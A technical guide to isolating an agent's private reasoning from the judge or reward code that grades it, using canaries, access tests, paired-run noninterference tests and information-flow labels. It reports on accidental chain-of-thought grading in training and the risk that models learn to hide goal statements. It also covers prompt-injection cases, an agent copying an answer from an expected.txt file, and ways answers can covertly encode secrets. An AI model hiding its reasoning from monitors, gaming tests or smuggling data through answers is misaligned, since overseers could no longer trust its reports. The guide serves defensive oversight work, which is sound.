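If truncation leaves part of a canary, a search for a shorter piece may find it. *Plant a canary token to detect system-prompt leaks*, a guide to the chatbot-testing tool pytest-wardenbot, recommends searching for a fixed prefix that all the canaries share. This works if the cut comes after the prefix, but no search can find a canary that was cut entirely.

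When planting canaries, engineers can prevent redaction by exempting them from the filter or by building them from ordinary words that don't resemble passwords. Twelve words drawn at random from a list of 2,048 give 132 bits of randomness. The store can refuse to save protected text that lacks a canary, and a script can add canaries to older records.

Paraphrase is the largest gap. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah compared several kinds of search on 1,000 excerpts from their agents' runs:

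| Method | Share of leaks found | Share of harmless excerpts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search for canaries | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| The same, plus patterns for data such as card numbers | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| Both, plus a language model that compares meanings | 93.4% | 4.8% |

The 8% figure is probably too pessimistic for the example service. Only some of the private data in the test consisted of explicit canaries, and the agents often paraphrased what they passed on. A programmer's mistake that sends the judge a whole record would leave the canary intact. But if the judge receives text that another model wrote after reading the reasoning, failing to find the canary is only weak evidence that no private data reached the judge, and engineers need other ways to track paraphrased data.

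### Side effects

The register is sensitive because anyone who has it can remove the canaries from stolen text. The record of the judge's inputs is also sensitive because it contains the reasoning whenever a leak has occurred. The engineers should keep both under an account that the judge cannot use.

If a failure report quotes the canary and goes to a log that the judge reads, the next search will find the canary there. The message in `check-log.ts` therefore gives only the run and the field.

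The register can hold a hash of each canary instead of the canary itself. The script then hashes every sequence of 32 hexadecimal digits in the record and compares the results with the hashes in the register. Someone who copied the register could not recover the canaries, because there are too many possibilities to try. However, the search can no longer find a canary with a wrong digit, because changing one digit produces a completely different hash.

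The agent may react to the canaries too. It rereads its earlier reasoning as it works, and a random string every 500 characters could distract it or end up in its answer. It might also infer from the strings that it is being tested. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview can probably recognise the company's secret-keeping tests as evaluations, and odd strings could make this easier.

It is therefore safer to remove the canaries in the function that builds the agent's prompt, just before it goes to the agent's model. The engineers should also remove them from any text used for training, or the model may learn to write such strings. The disadvantage is that if the agent quotes its reasoning in the final answer, the quotation contains no canary.

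After a leak, the team has to replace the canary, which pytest-wardenbot recommends treating like a leaked password. Copies of the old canary may remain in logs and caches and can set off the alarm even after the team has fixed the fault. This makes a new leak hard to distinguish from the old one. Using a new canary for each run solves this problem for new data. For older records, the team has to plant new canaries and delete the leaked copies.

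### Other kinds of canary

Security engineers use a similar marker, called a decoy credential, to detect intruders. It is a password or key that no legitimate program uses, left where an intruder might find it. An attempt to log in with it raises an alarm, so nobody has to search for the string. A decoy credential would not help with a judge that only reads the reasoning, because the judge would have no reason to log in with it.

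A canary in a system prompt helps detect users who trick a chatbot into revealing its instructions. The model is supposed to have those instructions and the user is not, so searching the output, as Vigil and Rebuff do, is the right check. *V.8 Monitoring and Anomaly Detection*, part of a set of security requirements for applications built on language models, also calls for alerts when such canaries appear in logs.

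A third kind marks test questions so that AI developers can keep them out of training data. These canary strings are public, so a developer can discard any document that contains one. Their use began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Anthropic reports using canary strings to keep the public, fixed datasets in its alignment evaluations out of training.

The blog post *reasons to care about canary strings* questions how well these strings keep test questions out of training data. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce canary strings, and that Google filters out test questions by other methods. A model that reproduces a string may not have trained on the questions, because online discussions of BIG-bench were meant to include the string too. A canary in the reasoning store is easier to interpret because the team keeps it private.

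### Reporting a leak or blocking it

A report from `check-log.ts` comes soon enough in a test before release, but may come too late in training. Redwood Research points out that the error that exposed reasoning to Anthropic's reward code went unnoticed for a long time. If the reasoning had contained canaries, a routine search of the reward code's inputs could have revealed the error much earlier, but only after it had affected some scores.

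To block a leak, the engineers can run the search in `send`, before the call to `fetch`:

```ts
if (containsCanary(body))
  throw new Error("Protected text in the judge's input");
```

CanaryRAG blocks leaks to users in a similar way. It releases each piece of the answer only after checking it together with the next piece, and it stops the answer if it finds a canary.

Blocking adds a short delay to every request, and a false alarm stops the judge from working. The check needs the register, which the judge must not be able to read, so a separate program between the judge and its language model can hold the register and run the check. On a match, this program should stop the request and report the fault. If it removed the reasoning and sent the rest, the faulty code could keep running unnoticed.

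React, a JavaScript library for building web pages, has experimental functions that block secrets without searching for planted strings. Some components of a React program run on the server and others run in the user's browser. React's *experimental_taintUniqueValue* describes how a programmer can register a password or key as tainted, so that React raises an error if the program tries to pass that value to a browser component. React's *experimental_taintObjectReference* describes a similar function for whole objects, such as a user's record. Neither function covers data sent to a judge, and React's documentation advises against using experimental versions of React in live services, but engineers could build something similar for `send`.

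They would need to avoid a limitation of React's approach, which is that values derived from a tainted value are not tainted. The documentation gives four examples:

- changing the value to capital letters
- joining it to other text
- converting it to base64
- taking a part of it

Next.js, a framework built on React, warns that copying a tainted object also produces an untainted one.

This would be a serious weakness for a judge, because assembling a prompt mostly means joining pieces of text. If the engineers marked the reasoning as tainted and a programmer then added "The agent wrote:" in front of it, the result would be a new, untainted string. A canary survives joining and copying because it is part of the text. Base64 encoding hides the data from both methods unless the canary search decodes it.

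React's documentation also warns against tainting short secrets such as PINs. An attacker who controls part of a request could try every possible PIN and see which one causes an error. A blocking canary check reveals matches in the same way, but an attacker cannot feasibly try all 2¹²⁸ possible canaries.

The log check is still useful when a blocking check is in place. Both can use the same search function. If the engineers later improve that function, for instance by adding base64 decoding, they can rerun it on the recorded inputs and find leaks that the blocking check let through.

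## How is the isolation tested?

A log check may find no canary because nothing leaks, or because it is searching an old log file. An import rule may report no violations because somebody turned it off. Engineers can tell a clean result from a broken check by using a positive control, a deliberate violation of the isolation that the check must report.

Some tools automate part of this. In ArchUnit, a rule fails by default if it matches no code, because a mistyped package name would otherwise produce a rule that always passes. Certora's *Common Pitfalls*, a guide to software that proves properties of programs, describes an option that tries to prove every rule twice. For the second attempt, the software replaces the rule's assertions with `assert false`, which no execution can satisfy. If the proof still succeeds, the rule covered no possible execution, so the original pass is not evidence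 that the property holds.

### A forbidden import

Savcı, in a programming tutorial on ArchUnit, adds a forbidden dependency to a small program to see the test fail. A build script can do the same for the judge:

1. Copy the source code to a temporary folder, so that the violation can't end up in the real code.
2. Add a forbidden import to the copy.
3. Run the exact command that the build uses.
4. Require a nonzero exit code, and require the report to list the expected rule as an error.

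The exit code alone is weak evidence because a typo in the rule file can also produce a nonzero code. In its default output format, dependency-cruiser uses the number of violations with severity `"error"` as its exit code. Unix-like systems keep only the remainder after dividing an exit code by 256, so 256 violations could look like none if nothing caps the number.

The three rules that protect the example store overlap, and one of them can hide a fault in another. The script therefore needs several forbidden imports, each with its own list of rules to look for:

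| Import added to the copy | Rules that must report an error |
|---|---|
| judge → store | `judge-not-to-store`, `judge-only-to-listed-code`, `store-only-from-agent` |
| judge → shared → store | the same three |
| judge → agent → store | `judge-not-to-store`, `judge-only-to-listed-code` |
| judge-v2 → store | `store-only-from-agent` |

This control catches many of the weak settings described earlier, such as a missing severity or an excluded folder.

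The test can still miss a problem if somebody renames `src/judge` to `src/grader`. The rules then match none of the judge's files, but a script that creates `src/judge/control.ts` still triggers the expected errors because it recreates the folder that the rules name. It is safer to add the import to the file that starts the judge in the live service, wherever that file now is.

### A read that the system must refuse

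The no-handle claim needs a test on the running system. The engineers save a harmless control text in the store and try to read it with the judge's own account. For a store in PostgreSQL, they can run the same query in two places:

```sh
# In the agent's environment: must print the control text
psql -c "SELECT text FROM reasoning WHERE run_id = 'control'"

# In the judge's environment: must fail with "permission denied"
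psql -c "SELECT text FROM reasoning WHERE run_id = 'control'"
```

`psql` is PostgreSQL's command-line program, and here it takes the account name and password from the environment.

The agent's query is the positive control. Without it, the test would also pass if the database were down or if somebody had renamed the table, in which case the judge might still be able to read it under its new name. The script should also check the reason for the refusal. PostgreSQL returns the error code 42501 for a missing permission and 42P01 for a missing table.

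The error message is less informative for files. If the judge's account isn't allowed to enter the store's folder, the operating system reports "permission denied" for every path inside it, even for files that don't exist. In a container that leaves the folder out, the correct result is "no such file", but a misspelt path gives the same result. So only a successful read by the agent shows that the path is right.

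Several mistakes can make this test misleading:

- The script runs under the build server's account. A refusal then shows only what the build server may read.
- The script switches to the judge's account but runs outside its container. It then has different environment variables, network access and inherited files from the real judge.
- To run both queries from one script, somebody puts the agent's password in the judge's environment. This opens the route that the test is supposed to rule out.

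The script should also confirm that the judge can save a verdict, because a judge whose password has expired can't log in and would pass every denied-read test.

The test should try to reach the protected data separately through the table, any views and backups, the internal web page, the traces, and every tool that the judge can call. For a search tool, the script can search for a phrase from the control text. It helps if somebody other than the people who set the permissions lists the routes, because those people may omit the ones they overlooked the first time. The engineers should repeat the test after each deployment and on a schedule, because permissions can change even when the code stays the same.

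### A canary sent on purpose

To test the log check, the engineers register a new canary, put it in an invented task, and send the task to the judge. The check must then report the canary with the right run and field. The task has to go through the function `send`. If the engineers wrote the canary directly into the log, the test would cover only the search and would pass even if `send` had stopped recording.

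A canary in the first prompt tests only one path, so engineers should also put canaries in a tool result, a retrieved passage and an earlier message. At least one should be in base64 if the search is meant to decode it. To test a check that blocks requests, the engineers can replace the judge's language model with a small test server that counts the requests it receives. The check passes only if that count stays at zero.

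In the live service, a daily control can also test whether the alarm reaches a person. The script should exempt only the canary sent that day, because exempting every run labelled "control" would let a real leak through if somebody gave another run that label. The operators also have to discard the judge's verdict on the invented task to keep it out of training.

### Why a single run cannot establish noninterference

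The tests so far check for events that should not happen, such as a successful read. The no-dependence claim is about what the judge would have done with a different store, and logs don't record that.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) make this difference precise in *Hyperproperties*. A trace is the sequence of states a system passes through in one execution. A trace property is a set of allowed traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in the set. Access control is a trace property because it requires every operation to match the rights of whoever requested it. One trace in which the judge opens the store without permission is enough to prove a violation.

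Noninterference is a requirement on a whole set of traces, which Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty. It is not a trace property, because one trace cannot show whether a system satisfies it. Suppose a log shows that the judge marked an answer as failing while the store held 6,000 words of reasoning. That verdict may be correct, but whether noninterference allows it depends on the verdict the judge would give with other reasoning in the store, which would appear in a different trace. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, where each inner set represents one system that the requirement allows. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods for specifying and checking hyperproperties.

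A hyperproperty is called 2-safety if two finite traces are always enough to show a violation. Noninterference is 2-safety for a judge without randomness, if a timeout counts as a verdict. The two traces that show a violation have the same task and answer but different store contents and different verdicts.

Self-composition is a proof technique that uses this fact. It joins a program P to a copy P′ with renamed variables, then checks an ordinary property of the combined program: if the public variables of P and P′ match at the start, they must match at the end. A paired-run test makes the same comparison on real runs. A single pair can refute noninterference, but the test cannot prove that noninterference holds for pairs the engineers did not try.

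Clarkson and Schneider also show that removing some of a system's possible behaviours can make it lose such a property. Their example is a system that unpredictably chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If a programmer then makes the system always output the secret bit, it reveals the secret, even though the old system could also have produced the same output. Engineers should therefore repeat the paired-run test after any change to the judge's settings, including one that only removes an option.

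### Running the judge twice

For the example service, a paired-run test could look like this:

```ts
for (const { task, answer } of savedRuns) {
  const [a, b] = twoVersionsOfReasoning();
  const first = await runJudge({ task, answer }, a);
  const second = await runJudge({ task, answer }, b);
  expect(second.requests).toEqual(first.requests);
  expect(second.verdict).toEqual(first.verdict);
}
```

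The function `runJudge` puts the given reasoning in the store, clears the judge's caches and runs the judge along with all the code that prepares its input, including the shared function that chooses the scoring instructions. The answer comes from a saved run because an agent with different reasoning might give a different answer.

The test replaces the judge's language model with a stand-in that returns fixed replies, because the real model's replies could vary by chance. It then compares, across two runs, every request that the judge's program sends to the model, including the settings and the model's name. Ordinary code assembles these requests, so once the engineers have fixed the clock and any random identifiers, even a one-character difference shows that the store affected the requests.

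If the requests are identical, the real model is equally likely to give any particular reply in both runs, unless the model has another source of information about the store. The test also has to compare the final verdicts, because code that runs after the model's reply might use the reasoning to adjust the score. The stand-in should return "pass" in some pairs and "fail" in others, in case the code adjusts only one kind of verdict.

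A judge with tools sends several requests, and each depends on the model's earlier replies. The engineers can record the real model's replies in the first run and replay them in the second. The first request that differs reveals the dependence on protected data. A replay covers only the tool calls that the model made in the recorded run, so testing the rarer ones takes many recorded runs.

Redwood Research proposes the same kind of test for the reward code used in training. Engineers would take random episodes, change only the chain of thought, and see whether the reward changes. Here the chain of thought is part of the episode's own record, so the test also covers the code that is supposed to remove it before grading. Redwood expects an automatic test could usually detect a reward difference larger than the grader's normal random variation. For smaller differences, comparing the grader's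 inputs is far more sensitive than comparing its rewards.

### Choosing the pairs at random

A programmer who writes the pairs by hand will probably choose short texts with different wording. Those pairs would miss the switch at 5,000 words because both texts would be shorter than that. Random generation helps only if the range of lengths is wide enough. If the test draws both lengths evenly between 0 and 10,000 words, about half the pairs will fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and a test with ten pairs will miss the switch only about once in a thousand runs. If it draws them between 0 and 1,000 words, it will never find the switch.

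Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014), in *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, measured how much the choice of tests matters. They designed a simple simulated computer that labels each number as secret or public, and wrote faulty versions of its labelling rules. A tool called QuickCheck then generated random programs, changed only the secret numbers in each to make a second version, and ran both versions. They made the pairs this way because two programs generated separately would almost never agree on all their public parts.

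They introduced six faults one at a time and measured how long QuickCheck took to find each. With instructions chosen evenly at random, it found only four of the six within five minutes. Programs ran for an average of 0.47 steps, mostly because they crashed when an instruction needed a number that wasn't there. When the generator chose instructions that would not crash the machine at that point, QuickCheck found all six faults, and the hardest took 1.2 seconds on average. One fault that had taken 83 seconds to find now took less than a millisecond.

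The same problem can affect the judge's test. If the invented tasks have the wrong format, the judge may reject them before scoring, and every pair will match because both runs return the same error. The engineers should count how many pairs reached the language model.

Hriţcu and colleagues also found faults faster when they compared more of the machine's state. In a larger version of the machine, QuickCheck failed to find one fault within five minutes when it compared only the memory and the program. When it also compared the rest of the public state, it found the fault in about 52 seconds on average. This supports comparing the judge's requests as well as its verdicts, since a leak may change a request long before it changes a verdict.

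QuickCheck also simplifies a failing test by trying smaller versions and keeping any that still fail. Suppose the judge's requests differ when the reasoning is 7,412 words long instead of 300. A script can shorten the longer text until removing one more word makes the difference disappear. If it stops at 5,001 words, the programmer can search the code for a limit of 5,000.

The paired-run test needs its own controls. When both runs contain identical reasoning, the test must find no difference. If it finds one, a timestamp or random identifier is probably still changing between runs. The engineers can also put the 5,000-word switch back into a temporary copy of the code and check that the test fails.

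### When only the verdicts are available

Sometimes the engineers cannot compare requests, for instance when another company runs the whole judge and returns only a verdict. They then have to run the judge many times with each store and compare the pass rates. Let p₁ and p₂ be the pass rates with two different stores. The usual approximation for the number of runs needed with each store is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

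The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning that a test of an unaffected judge would raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the given size. For a shift from 50% to 51%,

n = 7.84 × 0.4999 / 0.0001 ≈ 39,000.

The engineers would need about 39,000 runs with each store, or 78,000 in all. Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% takes only about 385 with each, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Checking many stores also produces false alarms, an average of two in 40 comparisons at the 5% level if the judge is unaffected.

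The formula assumes that the runs with one store are independent of those with the other. If the engineers could make the judge's model use the same random draws in both runs of a pair, any changed verdict would prove that the verdict depends on the store. If 1% of verdicts changed, about 300 pairs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. But hosted models often do not reproduce their output exactly, so this method is hard to rely on.

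### How many inputs to inspect

People can also read a sample of the judge's inputs. This may reveal summaries of the reasoning, which a canary search would miss. Redwood estimates that checking 100 random inputs to Anthropic's reward code would likely have caught the error that affected 8% of episodes.

If a fault affects a share p of episodes and the engineers inspect n at random, the probability that they miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For Anthropic's larger error, the probability of missing it in 100 inspections is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so 100 inspections would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

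| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 inspections find the fault | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

Nobody will read 30,000 prompts carefully, so finding rare faults requires an automatic search of every input. Engineers can still check a random sample to estimate how common a fault could be. If an inspector finds no reasoning in 100 random inputs, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of all inputs contain reasoning an inspector would recognise.

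The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise the fault when they see it. If they overlook half the cases in the 8% example, the chance of missing the fault rises from 0.02% to 1.7%. Redwood adds that somebody must first have clearly told the inspectors that the reasoning should not be there. Otherwise, a person checking whether scores look sensible might see a chain of thought in the input and not recognise it as a fault.

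How the engineers choose the sample matters too, because faults tend to cluster. Anthropic's larger error was confined to three kinds of training environment. Suppose a project has 200 environments of equal size, and 16 of them expose the reasoning in every episode. An engineer who inspects 20 episodes from each of five random environments reads 100 inputs but tests only five environments, and has about a 66% chance of missing the fault. If the 100 episodes are instead drawn at random from the whole project, that chance is 0.02%.

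Sampling every environment also helps to find faults in rare environments. If a faulty environment supplies only 0.01% of all episodes, a random sample will almost certainly miss it. If the fault affects every episode in that environment, taking one input from each of the 200 environments is certain to include a faulty episode. If it affects only a tenth of the environment's episodes, perhaps those that end in an error message, a 95% chance of detection requires 29 inputs from that environment.

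The best time for this inspection is before an environment first enters training. Redwood notes that a developer may not have a representative set of environments before training its first production model, but could at least catch the fault before training the next one. Redwood also suggests focusing some audits on especially influential parts of training, such as the end.

### What OpenAI could and could not rule out

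Redwood Research had credited OpenAI with apparently keeping its models' chains of thought free of training pressure. OpenAI later found that some of the language models it used as graders had received these chains of thought, according to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. It found this by building a system to detect such exposure automatically and scanning its earlier training runs. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (a trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task).

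If that figure applies to the whole of training, which is unclear from the review, 100 random inspections would have had a 78% chance of finding the fault. Afterwards, OpenAI had the harder task of working out whether the exposure had changed the model.

OpenAI compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from blind graders, which could not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two blind graders with slightly different instructions. Redwood accepts this as evidence against a large effect. But it thinks the two blind graders could plausibly have disagreed on, say, 3% of trajectories, and in that case the comparison could not rule out an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning.

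A small effect could still matter because the training was so large. Redwood Research guesses that it might have involved ten trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. If the reasoning affected 1% of the scores in 1.5% of the training, then

0.01 × 0.015 × 10¹³ = 1.5 billion tokens

were affected. Redwood finds it plausible that even so small a fraction exceeds the amount of training in almost all the research on how quickly such pressure damages a model's reasoning. OpenAI doesn't publish the actual scale.

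An effect could also be concentrated in a few important cases. In Redwood's hypothetical example, the model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the score only in those. That is 15 of every million trajectories. The review gives a figure ten times higher, which seems to be an error. Over time the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal, while its reasoning on other subjects stayed the same.

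OpenAI also found that a general measure of how well monitors could use the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the measure, but did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, and all but one involved more affected samples than any released model had. Redwood finds these experiments persuasive for the properties that OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. It doubts that they are conclusive for rare statements about a model's goals, which might change at a different rate.

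Redwood says the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern it would have had about deploying these models. It estimates a roughly 3% chance that training taught them to suppress such statements. It also warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, because other causes, such as training on earlier models' output, may do more to make reasoning unreliable.

As a more informative measurement, Redwood suggests taking the average difference between the rewards from graders with and without the reasoning, then dividing it by the standard deviation of rewards during training. This shows the size of the effect relative to the ordinary variation from which the model learns. The average should use absolute differences, because otherwise increases and decreases in score caused by the reasoning could cancel out.

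This investigation was difficult because OpenAI had to estimate an effect after the exposure. Testing before training is easier because the engineers only need to check whether any reasoning reaches the grader, and one recorded input that contains reasoning is enough to prove that it does.

### When to run each test

The cheaper tests can run with every build, while those that need live permissions, many runs or human readers have to run less often.

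| Test | What it detects | What it misses | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a forbidden import | An import rule that is off, too narrow or unable to stop the build | Access that doesn't depend on imports | Every build |
| Try to read the store as the judge | Excess permissions on the routes tried | Other routes, and reasoning that another program sends to the judge | After each deployment or change of permissions, and daily |
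| Send a canary to the judge | Faults in the recording, the search or the alarm | Paraphrases, and paths that the control did not use | Every build, and daily in the live service |
| Compare requests and verdicts with a stand-in model | Any effect of the tested store contents on the judge's program, including effects of length | Store contents and tool calls that the test did not include | A few pairs in every build, and thousands overnight |
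| Compare pass rates with the real model | Large effects by any route, known or unknown | Small shifts, unless there are tens of thousands of runs | Before a new version of the judge enters service |
| Read a sample of inputs | Summaries and other leaks that a person can recognise | Rare faults, and environments outside the sample | Before each new environment enters training, and at intervals during training |

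## What can the judge still learn from data it is allowed to see?

The agent in the example service could hand in this answer:

> 418. My own calculation gave 481, but a file called expected.txt said 418, so I used that.

The judge is allowed to read all of this, so it learns what the agent wrote in its private reasoning. Every check described so far would still pass. The judge's code imports nothing from the store, and its account can't open the store. The canary search finds nothing because the agent's program removes the canaries before the agent's model rereads its reasoning. The paired-run test passes because it changes the store but keeps the answer the same.

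A summary is harder to spot than a quotation. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) describe a test in which a web page contained hidden instructions for a research agent to paraphrase a confidential patient note in its memo. The memo gave the patient's cancer diagnosis and treatment but contained no exact text from the note that a search could find.

An answer can also give information away through what it leaves out. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, had an agent clean up a shared page that mixed genuine private records with invented ones. The entries the agent refused to delete showed which records were genuine. The judge can learn from omissions even though it isn't attacking the agent. If the agent usually explains how it checked a result, an answer without that explanation suggests that the agent skipped the check.

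The length and timing of answers reveal less. If the agent tends to write long explanations after struggling with a task, a long answer to an easy task suggests long reasoning. The judge's program can also record when each answer arrives. Engineers can remove most of the timing information by sending answers in batches at fixed times, but they can't hide the length of an answer the judge has to read.

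### Following a label through the service

Taint tracking follows labels instead of searching for text, so rewording the reasoning does not remove its label. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* divides the process into three steps, which would work like this in the example:

1. Label the data. The engineers use Denning's two levels, L for the task and H (confidential) for everything in the reasoning store.
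2. Pass the labels on. Each result gets the highest label among its inputs: label(f(a, b)) = max(label(a), label(b)).
3. Check before acting. The function `send` refuses any request to the judge's model that has the label H.

For one task, the labels develop as follows:

| Step | Inputs | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Load the task | None | L |
| Load the reasoning | None | H |
| Count the words of the reasoning | Reasoning (H) | H |
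| Choose the scoring instructions by that count | Word count (H) | H |
| Write the final answer | Task (L), reasoning (H) | H |
| Build the judge's request | Task (L), answer (H), instructions (H) | H, so `send` refuses it |

The tracker catches the 5,000-word switch, but it has to treat branches carefully. A programmer might write the switch like this:

```ts
let strict = false;
if (wordCount > 5000) strict = true;
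```

When the reasoning is short, the second assignment never runs. A tracker that changes a variable's label only when the program assigns to it would leave `strict` with the label L and miss the kind of implicit flow Denning described. Garby and colleagues found this fault in CaMeL. In their own language, a program stops with an error if it tries to add to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret.

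Labels can also list who may read each item. Data computed from two items is then open only to readers on both lists. In Microsoft's example, an agent reads one email that Alex and Priya may see and another that Alex and Marco may see. Only Alex may see a reply based on both, so the agent must not decide on its own to send it to Marco. In the service, the judge would be on the task's list but not the reasoning's, so it would not be on the list for an answer based on both.

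### The strict rule leaves nothing to grade

A tracker can detect which values a line of ordinary code uses, but nobody can see which parts of a prompt a language model uses. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the cautious rule that each model response inherits the labels of everything in its prompt. Under this rule the final answer is always labelled H, so the judge receives the task but no answer to score.

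Strict labels reduced the number of tasks that agents completed in two recent experiments. Both used AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that read untrusted data. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built an agent that writes a complete plan before it uses any tool and then checks the labels throughout the plan. The agent completed 53.0% of tasks without the label checks and 29.0% with them. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 as its model, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 of 48 with them on.

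These figures are only indirect evidence about a judge, because Girrens and Wang attribute most of the drop they report to integrity labels, which mark whether data is trustworthy and keep untrusted data from controlling important actions. The judge's problem is confidentiality, but it arises in the same way, because a useful result inherits a label from something the agent had to read.

### Moving data without reading it

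Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids some of these labels by keeping data out of the model's prompt. When a tool returns data that would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can put that name in a later tool call, and ordinary code fills in the contents. This lets an agent forward three emails to a colleague without reading them.

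Hiding data behind a variable works when the right steps are the same whatever the data contains. It would suit a judge that grades with a hidden answer key. The judge's model could ask a comparison tool to check the answer against the variable `key_1` and receive only "true" or "false". This doesn't help with the final answer, which the judge has to read to score. The service also can't hide the reasoning from the agent's own model, which wrote it.

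When a task depends on what a variable contains, FIDES can pass the contents to a second, isolated language model that has no tools and must reply in a fixed format. Prompt-injection attacks hide instructions in the data an agent reads. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every such attack in AgentDojo. When both agents had to obey the policies, FIDES also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the policy checks off, FIDES's added mechanisms reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

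FIDES provides a weaker guarantee than noninterference. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which rules out copying confidential data directly into public places but does not cover what an observer can infer from the path the program took. Their definition also leaves out timing. The 5,000-word switch would satisfy explicit secrecy, because each branch only selects a fixed set of instructions and copies none of the reasoning. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for agents, since it would forbid almost any public action after an agent had read something confidential.

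### Labels based on influence

A less cautious rule would pass on only the labels of inputs that affected the output. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages influenced a model's response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response needs only the labels of those messages and is about as useful as the original.

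If the agent can answer an easy task equally well without its saved reasoning, the service could generate the answer from the task alone and label it L. On a hard task, the reasoning affects the answer, so the label stays H. Developers mostly use reasoning models for hard tasks, where this method helps least. The choice of messages can also depend on the reasoning, so the choice itself may reveal a little about it.

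NeuroTaint, the tool that Cai and colleagues built, looks for influence after the agent has finished. It builds a graph from the logs to show how data moved between tool calls, stored memories and later sessions. For each sensitive action, such as sending an email, it then examines the sources that could have reached it:

1. It searches the action for a canary that it had added to the source.
2. It measures how much wording the source and the action share.
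3. It compares their meanings, first using the whole source and then shorter pieces of it.
4. If it has found nothing, it shows a language model the agent's history with the source replaced by neutral text, and asks whether the agent would still have taken the same action.

The fourth check can reveal influence that leaves no text behind, but it relies on one model's prediction of what another would do.

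Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with FIDES on 400 scenarios that they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, data from the source reached or influenced the action. They ran each scenario five times and counted it as flagged if a tool raised an alarm in at least three runs.

| Type of scenario | Number | Errors by NeuroTaint | Errors by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All real flows** | 200 | 13 missed | 92 missed |
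| Data influences a decision but leaves no text | 40 | 3 missed | 23 missed |
| Data passes between sessions or agents | 30 | 2 missed | 25 missed |
| Data passes through several rewordings | 42 | 7 missed | 11 missed |
| **All scenarios without a flow** | 200 | 16 false alarms | 106 false alarms |
| Source and action both occur, but are unconnected | 140 | 1 false alarm | 94 false alarms |
| Source and action share only a topic | 14 | 14 false alarms | 9 false alarms |

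The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES. It is designed to stop leaks before they happen, so it has to treat a path that could carry data as dangerous even when no data moved. It also raised no alarm in any scenario from four of the 20 frameworks, perhaps because of how Cai and colleagues connected it to them, and those four account for 40 of its 92 misses. In the other 16, it still missed 52 of 160 real flows. On two older test sets, which label unsafe actions instead of data flows, the two tools scored almost the same.

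NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the source and the action merely shared a topic. This weakness matters more for the judge because an agent's answer nearly always shares a topic with its reasoning, so NeuroTaint would probably flag many honest answers. It also works from finished logs, so it could help engineers investigate a leak but would not keep the reasoning from the judge.

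### Approving a narrow release

For most judges, somebody therefore has to declassify the answer. Declassification is easiest to review if one short function does all of it and the rest of the program can't change labels. Garby and colleagues make relabelling an explicit instruction in their language so that reviewers can find each use.

The function can limit what an answer reveals by restricting its format. Suppose the tasks are multiple-choice questions, and the agent's answer must be A, B, C or D. If a field has n possible values, it can carry at most

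log₂ n bits

of information, so a choice among four options carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Suppose the store contains one of 16 equally likely texts, and the agent's answer is one of four letters. Before seeing the answer, the judge would need log₂ 16 = 4 bits to identify the text. The agent could use the letters as a code by dividing the texts into four groups of four and assigning a letter to each group. The letter would then narrow the choice to four texts, and the judge would need log₂ 4 = 2 more bits. The answer would therefore reveal 2 bits, and no other code could reveal more on average, because there are only four letters to send.

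The limit also applies to guessing. If the store contains a random four-digit PIN, the judge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. One letter can raise that chance to at most 4 in 10,000, because the judge can make only one best guess for each of the four possible letters.

Wider fields reveal much more:

| Answer field | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 2 | 1 bit |
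| One of four options | 4 | 2 bits |
| A whole number from 0 to 999 | 1,000 | About 10 bits |
| 500 characters, each one of 95 | 95⁵⁰⁰ | About 3,285 bits |

FIDES builds this distinction into its labels, which record each value's type as well as its confidentiality. A policy can then allow a true-or-false value computed from confidential data but block free text computed from the same data. FIDES enforces the format with constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing output that doesn't fit.

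Several details can weaken the two-bit limit:

- A missing answer is a fifth possible value, which raises the limit to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.
- The limits for separate answers add up. An agent that wanted to reveal a random 128-bit password could do so in 64 answers.
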